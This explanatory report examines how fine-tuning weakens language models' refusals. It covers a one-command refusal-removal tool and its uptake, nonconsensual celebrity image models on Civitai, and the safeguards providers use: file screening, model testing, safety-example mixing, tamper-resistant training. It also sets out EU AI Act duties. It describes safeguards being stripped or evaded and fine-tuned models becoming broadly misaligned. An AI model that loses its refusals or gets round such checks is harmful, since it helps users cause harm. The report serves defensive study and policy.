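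*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines the loss of safety in 14 public models, nine based on Llama 3.2 1B and five on Qwen3 1.7B. Some had been adapted for ordinary tasks such as writing code, and others had been trained on harmful data. The researchers favoured well-documented models and deliberately included unsafe ones, so their sample can't show what share of ordinary fine-tunes no longer refuse harmful requests.

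Researchers could estimate that share by drawing fine-tunes at random from Hugging Face, excluding those that advertise the removal of refusals, and sending the same harmful requests to each model and to the one it was made from. A sample of 400 would give the share to within about five percentage points. No published study appears to have done this. In the laboratory, fine-tuning on harmless data had effects ranging from almost nothing to the loss of most refusals, so an eye doctor who downloads someone else's medical model should test its refusals before adding her own examples.

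### After removal became easier

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required some knowledge of its internal workings. In November 2025, a free program made it possible to do this with a single typed command. An interviewee told Michigan Public that this was once a job for a senior employee at a leading AI lab, and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it.

Figures from 10a Labs allow a comparison of the periods before and after the program's release. The program accounted for 55.5% of new modified models in November and 54% in early 2026. The table assumes 54% throughout and leaves out compressed copies:

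| Monthly average | 22 months before | 4.5 months after |
|---|---|---|
| New modified models | 89 | 338 |
| Made with the program | 0 | about 183 |
| Made in other ways | 89 | about 155 |
| Accounts publishing their first such model | about 29 | about 92 |

The number of new models nearly quadrupled and the number of new publishers roughly tripled, which is good evidence that ease matters. But models made in other ways also increased by about three quarters, so the program probably wasn't the only cause. Some of these may be mislabelled, since 21% of all the originals carry no sign of how they were made. An average over 22 months also hides any growth during that time, so if output was already climbing by October 2025, the comparison exaggerates the program's effect.

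The new publishers weren't necessarily beginners. The program runs from a command line, and its users published an average of 4.6 models each, with about half publishing more than one.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on these models on GitHub, a site for sharing program code, and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, before the program existed, as software for downloading and running models with one command was maturing. The timing suggests that the difficulty of running modified models held developers back more than a shortage of them did.

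### Image models of real people

LoRA works for image models as well as language models, and it can teach an image model a particular person's face. In November 2023, Civitai (2023) introduced a trainer on its website, describing it as a "simple wizard" suitable even for first-time users. Users needed no graphics card of their own because the training ran on the company's computers.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai by December 2024, with 14.9 million downloads. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found a similar number, 33,804, or 15% of the 221,304 items it surveyed.

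Four fifths of the celebrity models used LoRA. According to the models' descriptions and online tutorials, making one took as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hawkins and colleagues report these figures but did not train a model to check them.

They also hand-labelled 2,083 models of identifiable people from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding rarely downloaded ones, and found that 96% depicted women. Many of the models' descriptions hinted at sexual use. Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual images of real people but didn't clearly ban models that could produce them. Not all the subjects were famous. Someone had tagged one woman's likeness "Celebrity", though she had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

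The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. Another 1,397 accounts had uploaded one each. If those accounts belonged to the beginners, then beginners made about 4% of the models. This estimate is rough at best, because an experienced user may upload only one model and a beginner may upload none. Neither survey reports how many models were made with Civitai's own trainer.

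People who couldn't train a model could pay someone else to do it. Civitai let users post "bounties", rewards in a virtual currency for the best model of a chosen style or person. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reports at least one bounty for a model of a private person with no significant online presence.

### Civitai's ban on real people

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, even if the content was innocent. Its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), says the change was required to continue talks with payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company also cited new regulations in the United States and Europe.

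Under the ban, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Reporters used a list of the deleted models to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. More have probably survived on other sites and on users' own computers. Tensor.Art, another large site, later restricted celebrity models, also under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

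Two studies show that deleted models can remain available, but neither measures how often this happens. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) covers models that people shared on 4chan, an anonymous forum, for making fake nude images. Almost all the links led to one archive site, and 63% of the models there had been deleted from their original host at least once. The sample includes only models that people were still sharing, so it can't show what fraction of deleted models disappeared for good.

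In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models that broke at least one major site's rules. They found 997 that Civitai had removed but users could still reach through an archive. Only 935 of the 23,947 models in their collection depicted real people. However, they searched for terms such as "nudify", which would miss many models labelled only with an actress's name, so the low count doesn't mean that the ban had eliminated nearly all of the earlier 34,439.

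Wang and colleagues also describe a sudden migration from Civitai to the archive on 24 April 2025. Civitai had tightened its content rules the day before, but it didn't ban models of real people until a month later, so that ban can't explain the migration. Because the archive collects models from other sites, the apparent migration could also be a bulk import rather than thousands of makers deciding to move.

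*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) looked for displacement in 282,154 posts on 4chan. Mentions of models and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, which the researchers consider a possible effect of the ban. But their data begins on 9 June, more than two weeks after the announcement, so they can't compare the forum before and after. Only 3.7% of requests for images or resources got a reply that supplied one. People who couldn't make their own images evidently had trouble getting them there, though the researchers' software may have missed some replies.

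Medeiros and colleagues see the ban as evidence that hosting companies can act effectively. The ban ended open distribution on the largest site, which must have made these models harder for casual users to find. None of these studies measures whether people made fewer fake images because of the ban.

### Open weights or easy tools

These repositories can offer modified models for download only because the original models have open weights, which makers need in order to change them. Open releases also appear to have contributed to some increases in uploads. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its Flux image model, nine months after Civitai had introduced its trainer. By December, 44% of the new LoRA models for Flux on the site depicted real people. Sokhansanj also found that new uncensored language models surged after major open releases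 and that growth slowed in 2025, when fewer notable models appeared.

Flux doesn't cleanly separate the two causes, however. Hawkins and colleagues point out that it produced better images than earlier open models and was cheaper to customise, so its release also made modification easier. For language models, the increase after November 2025 is hard to explain by open weights alone, because people had been able to download and modify such models for years. Easier tools appear to increase how many people modify open models.

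One uncensored language model can serve any number of users, so another hundred modified versions of the same original add little danger. A single family of models already powers 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found. With image models, each new one may target a different person. Skilled uploaders mostly choose women who are already famous. A private person is more at risk from someone she knows, who is more likely to be a beginner. Someone who makes a model of a classmate has little reason to publish it, so easy training tools probably do the most harm through models that don't appear in public repositories.

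Beginners may not need to train a model to cause harm. Medeiros and colleagues found links on Reddit to 54 commercial apps that produce fake nude images from an ordinary photograph. They cite reports that students at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have used such tools on classmates since 2023. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* found almost no safeguards in the ready-made apps that users run on Hugging Face. If most beginners use such services, restricting model training would protect few of their victims.

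Training records could show how much the easy tools add. Civitai could report how many models of real people its trainer produced, how many of the users who made them had never trained a model before, and how many kept the model private. The effect of the ban is less informative because the ban removed hosted models and their search listings at the same time.

For language models, researchers could estimate the one-command program's effect if it worked with some open models months before others. Suppose that during those months, new uncensored versions rose from 20 to 80 a month for the supported models and from 20 to 35 for the rest. The program would then account for about 45 of the 60 extra monthly versions, and other causes for 15. This estimate would be too high if makers had merely switched to the supported models.

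Researchers could make the same comparison with downloads, which are a closer measure of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* provides weekly download figures for 851,000 models on Hugging Face, but they stop in August 2025, three months before the program appeared. Even complete download figures wouldn't measure harm. To measure harm, police and victim-support groups would have to record which model or app an offender used, and whether the offender had trained it, commissioned it or found it online.

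## Safeguards in fine-tuning services and in open models

A repository can ban a modified model only after someone has made it. A hosted fine-tuning service can act sooner, because the training file and the finished model are both on the provider's computers. The provider can vet the customer, screen the training examples, test the finished model, refuse to release it, and filter its output when it is in use.

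The clinic's support bot is a useful test of these checks because its 6,000 training replies include a former employee's advice about tap water but nothing hateful or violent.

### Services that still accept the file

In December 2026, the clinic's choice of service depends on whether it is already a customer. OpenAI no longer accepts organisations new to fine-tuning, and on 2 July it stopped accepting those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027, so a model trained on the last day OpenAI accepts new fine-tuning jobs would be available for about nine days.

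Under a schedule Microsoft published in mid-2026, existing Azure customers can fine-tune six OpenAI models until at least April 2027 and run the resulting models until October 2027. Fine-tuning of those models was due to end for new customers in October 2026.

Google Cloud is still expanding its fine-tuning service and made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November. Amazon's Bedrock service offers fine-tuning of several models, including Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. A clinic starting from scratch would therefore probably use Google or Amazon, although OpenAI and Microsoft give the clearest public descriptions of how they test a finished model.

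### Vetting the customer

Providers mostly vet customers for signs of misuse. In May, Microsoft (2026) opened reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 under "gated" general availability, which normally means customers need approval. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company may block individual end users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks risky. Amazon may ask a customer to explain suspicious use and suspend the account if the customer doesn't reply, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

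Since 11 November, Google's customers have been able to attach an anonymous identifier to each end user's requests. If one patient abused the clinic's bot, Google could then trace the violation to that patient and would have less reason to cut off the whole clinic.

The clinic would pass all of these checks because it has no bad intentions and the checks don't test whether a customer knows how to evaluate a model.

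### Screening the training file

Azure screens the training file for harmful content before fine-tuning starts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* lists four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If content in any category exceeds a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the run. Customers can't change the thresholds.

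OpenAI also rejects files that it considers unsafe, but customers can't always tell why. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on the company's forum, a customer says the fine-tuning service refused a file even though OpenAI's public moderation tool had approved almost every example in it. Another customer reported the same problem, but two complaints don't show how common such rejections are.

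Screening would probably catch openly racist answers like those Gulati and Raval used to train their vision-language model. It wouldn't catch the tap-water advice, which contains no violence or hate. It could also raise false alarms at a clinic, because correct replies about overdoses or self-injury contain the words and topics the filter looks for. Harmless data can weaken refusals too, and even a perfect filter for harmful content wouldn't prevent that. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) treats checks on individual examples as insufficient.

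### Testing the finished model

Testing a model after fine-tuning can show whether it has stopped refusing harmful requests, whatever the cause. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes an assessment in 13 categories, including hate, sexual content, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a threshold for failed answers. If a model exceeds the threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which category it failed.

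Azure simulates a conversation with the new model and checks it for the same four kinds of harm it looks for in the training file. Microsoft keeps only the result of this check. If the model produces too much of any one kind of harm, Azure refuses to deploy it and again doesn't charge for the run.

Azure's four categories don't include malware, fraud, economic harm or political campaigning. These are the tasks models became most willing to help with when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned them on everyday instructions. OpenAI's category for illegal acts should cover at least malware and fraud. Microsoft wrote its guide for GPT-4o and GPT-4, so it may have added categories since.

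A customer whose model fails may not know what to do next. Azure's sample message tells customers to review their training data and resubmit the job. That is good advice if the data contains abuse, but a customer whose harmless examples had weakened the model's refusals would find nothing wrong in the file. OpenAI's guide is more helpful because it suggests looking for areas that need more training data, which could mean adding examples of refusals.

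Chance also affects whether a model passes a safety test. OpenAI does not state its thresholds or the number of test prompts, but a hypothetical service might send 100 prompts in each category and block any model that gives more than five bad answers. A model that gives bad answers 4% of the time would then fail a given category about one time in five, and a model that gives them 8% of the time would pass it about one time in five.

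The fine-tuning service can also change. In the forum post *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset that had once produced an acceptable GPT-4.1 mini model now produced one that failed safety evaluations, with the same random seed and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again.

These tests are less suited to detecting emergent misalignment, which may appear only in answers to harmless questions. Betley's team and Dubiński's team both fine-tuned closed OpenAI models and were able to query the misaligned models afterwards. Unless the teams had special access, the checks in place at the time did not block those models.

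### What Google's form asks for

A customer can fine-tune Gemini in a web browser by choosing a model and a region, uploading a file and pressing a button. The form described in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* also has fields for the number of passes through the data, the number of added parameters and the learning rate. Google recommends leaving these at their defaults for the first job because they gave the best output quality in its benchmarks. But Kim and colleagues found that the settings that give the best task scores don't always preserve refusals.

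The customer can supply a second file to get validation figures during training. For the clinic, these figures would measure how closely the model imitates more of the clinic's own replies. Google also offers an automatic evaluation after training, but the sample metric measures fluency. In December 2025, Google Cloud listed this evaluation as available only through code.

Google Cloud's 2026 tuning overview doesn't mention screening the training file or testing the tuned model for safety. Google may run checks that it doesn't describe, but without a published promise, customers should assume that nobody has tested the model's refusals.

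### Filters on live conversations

A filter on live messages can catch some of what earlier checks missed, because it works the same way whatever caused the model to write something harmful. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that block harmful responses from Gemini, some with thresholds that customers can adjust. Adjustable thresholds are useful for a clinic, where a strict filter might block ordinary anatomy. But they also let someone who finds the filter annoying turn it down without knowing that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals.

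Amazon holds customers responsible for the data they put into Bedrock and the content that comes out. It uses automated detection to look for violations of its terms, and may block images that appear to show child sexual abuse. AWS says customers of Nova Forge, a more advanced Amazon service for building versions of its Nova models, can configure the model's safety and moderation settings. This control is useful to experts, but beginners may not know what to configure.

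The table shows what each check could find if the provider ran it well:

| Check | Openly harmful training examples | Lost refusals | Harm on other subjects | Wrong eye-care advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting the customer | No | No | No | No |
| Screening the examples | Usually | No | No | No |
| Testing the finished model | Indirectly | Often | Sometimes | No |
| Filtering live messages | No | Some harmful answers | Some harmful answers | No |

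Safety tests do not show whether the customer's data is wrong for the task because, like drift monitors, they have no correct answers to compare with. The bot could pass OpenAI's tests in all 13 categories and still tell patients to rinse their lenses in tap water.

OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations and suggests holding back part of the training dataset for this, but the clinic's held-back replies would contain the former employee's mistakes too. OpenAI has scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on 30 November 2026 and directs customers to a separate tool, Promptfoo.

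### Mixing safety examples into training

Providers can also change the training itself. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model only for imitating the customer's replies. A provider can add harmful requests *h*, each paired with a refusal *r*, so that training minimises

Loss = −Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ) − Σ log *p*(*r*ⱼ | *h*ⱼ)

The first sum covers the clinic's messages *u* and replies *a*, and the second covers the safety examples. A parameter change that makes refusals less likely now increases the loss, which counts against that change during training.

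Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) that models became substantially safer when about 3% of their training data consisted of safety examples. For the clinic's file, that would be about 180 examples. Adding safety examples did not significantly reduce performance on standard benchmarks, but adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The experiment started from models without safety training, so it is better evidence that safety examples can teach refusals than that they preserve refusals a model has already learned.

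Over-refusal matters at a clinic, where a model may refuse to tell a patient what to do after swallowing eye drops. Google warns developers that a model tuned too heavily for safety can lose other important capabilities.

Amazon offers something similar for a different purpose. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) describes blending a customer's data with data that Amazon has selected. HKU SPACE's *Nova Forge SDK series part 2*, a copy of an Amazon tutorial, says this helps a model keep its general abilities while it learns a new subject. The blend could also include safety examples, but a model can keep its general abilities and still stop refusing requests. Guo and colleagues' LoRA-trained Llama stopped refusing many requests, though its general knowledge barely changed.

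### Limiting how far the parameters move

A provider can instead keep the new model close to the original. It can lower the learning rate, train only a small set of added parameters, or add a penalty to the loss that grows with the size of the change. The last of these turns the aim into

Loss = −Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ) + *λ*‖Δ*θ*‖²

where Δ*θ* is the change in the parameters and *λ* sets how much the provider cares about keeping it small. If *λ* is too high, the model stays safe because it has learned almost nothing from the clinic.

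Kim and colleagues' gentler settings cut Llama 2's harmful compliance on Alpaca by more than half but lowered its score for following instructions by about 6%. On Dolly, the same settings improved that score.

Google's standard fine-tuning method trains added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. According to Google Cloud, this needs less computing power than training every parameter. Any protection it gives to the model's refusals of harmful requests is a side effect, and the size of that effect on Gemini is unknown.

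### Scoring the risk of each example

How far fine-tuning moves a model's parameters is a crude measure of risk, because a small change in one direction can do more damage than a large change in another. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead measure the direction of the change.

They first make a safer and a more harmful version of the same model, using training examples chosen for that purpose. The difference between each version's parameters and the original's gives a "safety direction" and a "danger direction". They then calculate how a single training step on each ordinary example would change the parameters, and compare that change with both directions. For an example *z*, the score is

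Risk(*z*) = Σ [cos(Δ*W*ₘ, *D*ₘ) − cos(Δ*W*ₘ, *S*ₘ)], summed over the parts *m* of the model

Δ*W*ₘ is the change the example would cause in one part of the model, and *D*ₘ and *S*ₘ are the danger and safety directions in that part. The cosine is 1 if two changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An example gets a high score if it would push the model towards its harmful version more than towards its safe one, even if a person reading the example would see nothing wrong.

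To test the scores, Wang and colleagues drew five groups of 1,000 examples from Dolly, from riskiest to safest, and trained a separate model on each. They used LoRA and ten passes through the data. The table gives the harmful compliance rates:

| Training group | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 71.3% | 79.8% | 45.3% |
| Second | 29.5% | 57.3% | 14.7% |
| Middle | 10.2% | 37.5% | 5.5% |
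| Fourth | 7.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Safest | 2.6% | 4.7% | 0.4% |

These are large differences between sets of everyday instructions that an ordinary content filter would pass. They are also more encouraging than Guo and colleagues' results, in which Llama 3.1 still complied with more than half of harmful requests after training on the examples ranked least dangerous. Guo's team trained all the parameters with harsher settings, which may explain why selecting examples helped much less.

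The approach is weakest on task performance. The main results cover only safety, so they don't show how well the models learned from each group. If the clinic kept only the safest fifth of its 6,000 replies, the remaining 1,200 might not cover the questions patients ask most. The scores also wouldn't identify the former employee's mistakes, because they measure a threat to refusals, not whether advice about lenses is correct.

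Wang's team also tried a simpler method, ranking examples with an existing model that rates the safety of text. The average gap in harmful compliance between the riskiest and safest groups was 44 percentage points, compared with 50 for the new method. The simpler ranking was less reliable for the groups in between, but it might be enough for a service that only wants to flag the worst examples.

The clinic couldn't calculate the new scores without access to the model's parameters, but a provider could, perhaps with a smaller model. When Wang's team used scores from Qwen3 8B to select data for the 32B version, harmful compliance ranged from 28.9% for the riskiest group to 2.0% for the safest. The scores transferred less well from Qwen to Llama 3.1, where harmful compliance was 28.0% even for the safest group.

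### Retesting after training

The same experiments suggest that a service that tests only an early version of a model could approve it just before further training makes it much less safe. Early in Qwen3 8B's training on 5,000 Dolly examples, its parameters moved quickly in the danger direction, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the parameters moved more slowly, and the score dropped below 1.

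OpenAI keeps a copy of the model from each of the last three passes through the training data, and Google also saves intermediate copies. A service could test every copy and offer the safest one that performs the customer's task well enough. That copy might not be the earliest, because the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested often became less safe during the first two passes and then recovered.

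Testing doesn't alter the model, so it doesn't directly reduce task performance, but it does take time and money. A single result also isn't very precise, as Fraser and colleagues found with 150 versions of two starting models. Two Llama runs that differed only in the random seed had results of 73% and 82%. A service with a pass mark between those figures would have approved one and blocked the other, although either would be a bad choice for a clinic.

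A customer can't assume that a model will pass a test just because the previous version did. Adding a few hundred new replies and training again produces a new model, which needs a new test.

### Open models without an operator

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by several members of Qi's team, argued that hosted fine-tuning makes closed models nearly as risky as open ones. The warning was fair for services that trained on whatever customers uploaded. It applies less to a service that tests the fine-tuned model and can refuse to deploy it, though the brief was right that no available defence could guarantee safety.

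With an open-weight model, none of these checks is compulsory. The eye doctor can download it, train it on her own computer and put it online without anyone screening the file or testing the result. The model's developer can recommend a test but can't make her run it, so any safeguard she can't skip has to be in the parameters she downloads.

*Tamper-resistant training* tries to put one there. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeatedly simulate an attack during the developer's training. They copy the model, fine-tune the copy to recover a dangerous ability, and measure how much it recovers. They then adjust the original so that the next attack will work less well, while a second part of the loss rewards it for staying useful:

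Loss = average harm after attack(*θ*) + *λ* × loss of ordinary ability(*θ*)

On a test of hazardous biology knowledge, their version of Llama 3 8B still scored fairly close to chance on average after a range of attacks. But the safeguard also caused a large drop, of roughly 12 points, in the model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

The protection was also less durable than it first appeared. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to an attack, such as a different random seed, could defeat defences of this kind. A developer can simulate only some of the ways people will later train a model. Training on the clinic's ordinary file might weaken the safeguards less than a deliberate attack would, but experiments on attacks can't establish whether the model would still refuse harmful requests afterwards.

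### Removing dangerous material before pretraining

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tried to teach them the missing material.

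The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. If the clinic's replies average 200 tokens each, its whole file holds 1.2 million tokens, none of them about biological weapons. The clinic would therefore be very unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident.

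Filtering limits what a model can reveal once its refusals are gone, but it doesn't preserve the refusals themselves. It works best for harms that depend on rare technical knowledge. A model needs no such knowledge to write insults, help with a simple fraud or tell someone to rinse contact lenses in tap water. Developers could hardly remove everything people might misuse without also removing much of what makes a model useful.

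The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the conversation. If the clinic's bot could search the web, it might find the information that the model's developer had filtered out. Filtering can't help with models that people have already downloaded, because the developer would have to train new ones from scratch.

### What a no-code tool could switch on by default

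Without asking the customer anything, a hosted service could screen training files, mix in safety examples, use conservative training settings and test each finished model. OpenAI and Microsoft already screen files and test models by default. Google's standard method limits how many parameters change. OpenAI may also have added safeguards to the training itself, as Fraser and colleagues suspected, but its guide does not mention any.

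None of the four providers' guides describes adding safety examples to every customer's training file or scoring each training example for its risk of weakening the model's refusals. Adding safety examples would be easier to introduce. The provider could write them once, keep a separate set for testing, and check that the model still answers harmless questions. Risk scores would need more work, and beginners would need advice on what to do with a risky example that is also correct and useful.

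An agent that trains open models could do much of this too. Hugging Face's plugin already includes an evaluation tool, but users have to ask for it. The agent could instead send the same few hundred harmful requests to the original and fine-tuned models before uploading anything, and show the user how often each one complied. The test would add to the thirty-cent bill in Hugging Face's example, but it would run even if the user didn't know that fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

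## European law: when the user of a tool becomes the responsible provider

In the European Union, the duty to test a finished AI system usually falls on the business that built it, even if a no-code tool did all the technical work. The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides most of the responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and launches it under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. Providers have many more duties, and someone who thinks of herself as the user of a tool can easily be a provider.

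A hypothetical recruitment agency has eight employees, none of whom has studied machine learning. It uses a hosted no-code tool to fine-tune an open-weight language model on 10,000 old job applications and the resulting decisions. The system carries the agency's name and ranks new applicants for interviews.

### Provider and deployer at once

The agency is a provider under the definitions in *Article 3*, from the European Commission's online copy of the Act, because it developed a system and put it into service under its own name. It doesn't have to sell the system to be a provider, since putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. It is also the deployer, because its staff use the system at work.

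The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out other ways to become the provider of a high-risk system. A business can put its name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, make a substantial modification to one, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For the agency, the two articles lead to these results:

| What the agency does | Provider | Deployer |
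|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a model and ranks its own applicants | Agency | Agency |
| Fine-tunes a model and sells the system to employers | Agency | Employers |
| Buys a finished ranking system and uses it as sold | Seller | Agency |
| Puts its own name on a finished ranking system and resells it | Agency | Its customers |
| Tells a general chatbot to rank applicants | Probably the agency | Agency |

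In the last case, the agency hasn't trained anything, but it has given the chatbot a new purpose, and Article 25 can apply without any change to the model. Courts have yet to confirm this reading.

The company behind the no-code tool isn't the provider in this scenario, because it supplied a means of building systems rather than a system for ranking applicants. It would be a provider if it sold a ready-made ranking system under its own name.

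### The duties of a high-risk provider

The Act lists hiring among its high-risk uses, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. It exempts some systems on the list that pose no significant risk, such as one that only sorts documents by type, but never a system that profiles people. Ranking applicants by their suitability is profiling, so the agency has the full set of duties:

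| Duty | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify how the ranking could harm applicants, reduce those risks and keep reviewing them |
| Data | Check that the training, validation and test data are relevant and representative, and look for bias |
| Records | Write technical documentation and make the system keep logs |
| Human oversight | Write instructions and let a person understand and override the ranking |
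| Performance | Reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and security |
| Approval | Set up a quality management system, assess the system, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register it in an EU database |
| After launch | Monitor the system, correct faults and report serious incidents |

As the deployer, the agency must also follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants about the system. For a small firm, the maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower, so an agency with a turnover of €1 million would risk up to €30,000.

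These duties cover many of the faults that non-experts miss. For example, the Act defines test data as data for an "independent evaluation", and the agency's test is not independent if people who applied for several jobs appear in both the training and test data. But the agency has to notice this itself, because among the listed uses the Act requires an outside assessor only for some biometric systems. The non-experts whom Yang and colleagues interviewed judged their models almost entirely by accuracy. An agency that did the same could declare in good faith that its system complies when it does not.

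Checking for bias may also require data on ethnicity or disability that the agency's old files don't contain. Since July 2026, the Act has let providers process this sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, isn't adequate. The agency must restrict access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

### The digital omnibus and the new dates

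None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists employment among the uses with the December 2027 date. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

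The omnibus also makes compliance cheaper for small firms by introducing a simplified form they will be able to use for their technical documentation. It weakens the AI literacy rule, which already applies. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The agency could probably comply by giving its staff a short course that doesn't cover data leakage.

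If the agency launches its system before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply until it significantly changes the system's design. A careful builder would retest the model as the job market changes and perhaps retrain it on recent applications. But the omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining is a significant change, so the agency might leave an ageing model alone to avoid those duties.

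### What the toolmaker owes the agency

The agency can't document its system without help, since it may not know how the original developer trained the model or which settings the no-code tool chose. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The omnibus added AI models to the list of supplied items.

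Suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. The company behind a paid no-code tool must therefore make an agreement with the agency, while the volunteers behind a free training library need not. The developer of the open-weight model also appears to need an agreement, although it may not know that the agency exists. Standard terms might solve this problem, and the Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary ones.

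Article 25(2) requires the original provider of a finished system to help anyone who turns it into a high-risk one. The provider must supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and ways it can fail, and give access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in a chatbot's terms of service could therefore leave the agency with all the duties of a provider but much less information about the system.

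### One third of the original training compute

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one the agency started from. Their providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who must comply when someone other than the provider fine-tunes a model.

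Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute (the number of calculations) used to train the original. Even then, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the new provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

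The usual estimate for a language model is six calculations per parameter for each token:

Compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the agency's model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Each of the agency's 10,000 applications contains about 1,000 tokens, so one pass through all of them uses 10 million tokens.

| | Calculation | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 7.2 × 10²³ |
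| One third of it | 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The agency's fine-tuning | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

One pass through the agency's file uses two millionths of the threshold, and three passes would use only six millionths. The agency would need five billion applications to reach the threshold in one pass. LoRA would reduce the agency's figure because it skips some of the calculations.

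A builder who doesn't know and can't estimate the original compute can use a fixed threshold instead. The law firm Freshfields gives this as a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The agency uses about 14 millionths of the lower threshold.

The agency therefore falls far outside the model rules, but it is still the provider of a high-risk system because that status depends on the system's purpose. The same fine-tuning would bring few duties if the system wrote job advertisements instead of ranking applicants.

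Compute is a reasonable measure of how much a model has learned, but it doesn't reliably show how much safety the model has lost. Guo and colleagues made Llama 3.1 comply with three quarters of harmful requests by training it on 100 ordinary examples. Deliberately removing a model's refusals also takes very little compute. The one-third rule exempts most people who modify a model from paperwork, even when their fine-tuning has made it less safe.

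### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act provides for fines but doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does, for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the original text said "after" that date and a correction made the start a day earlier.

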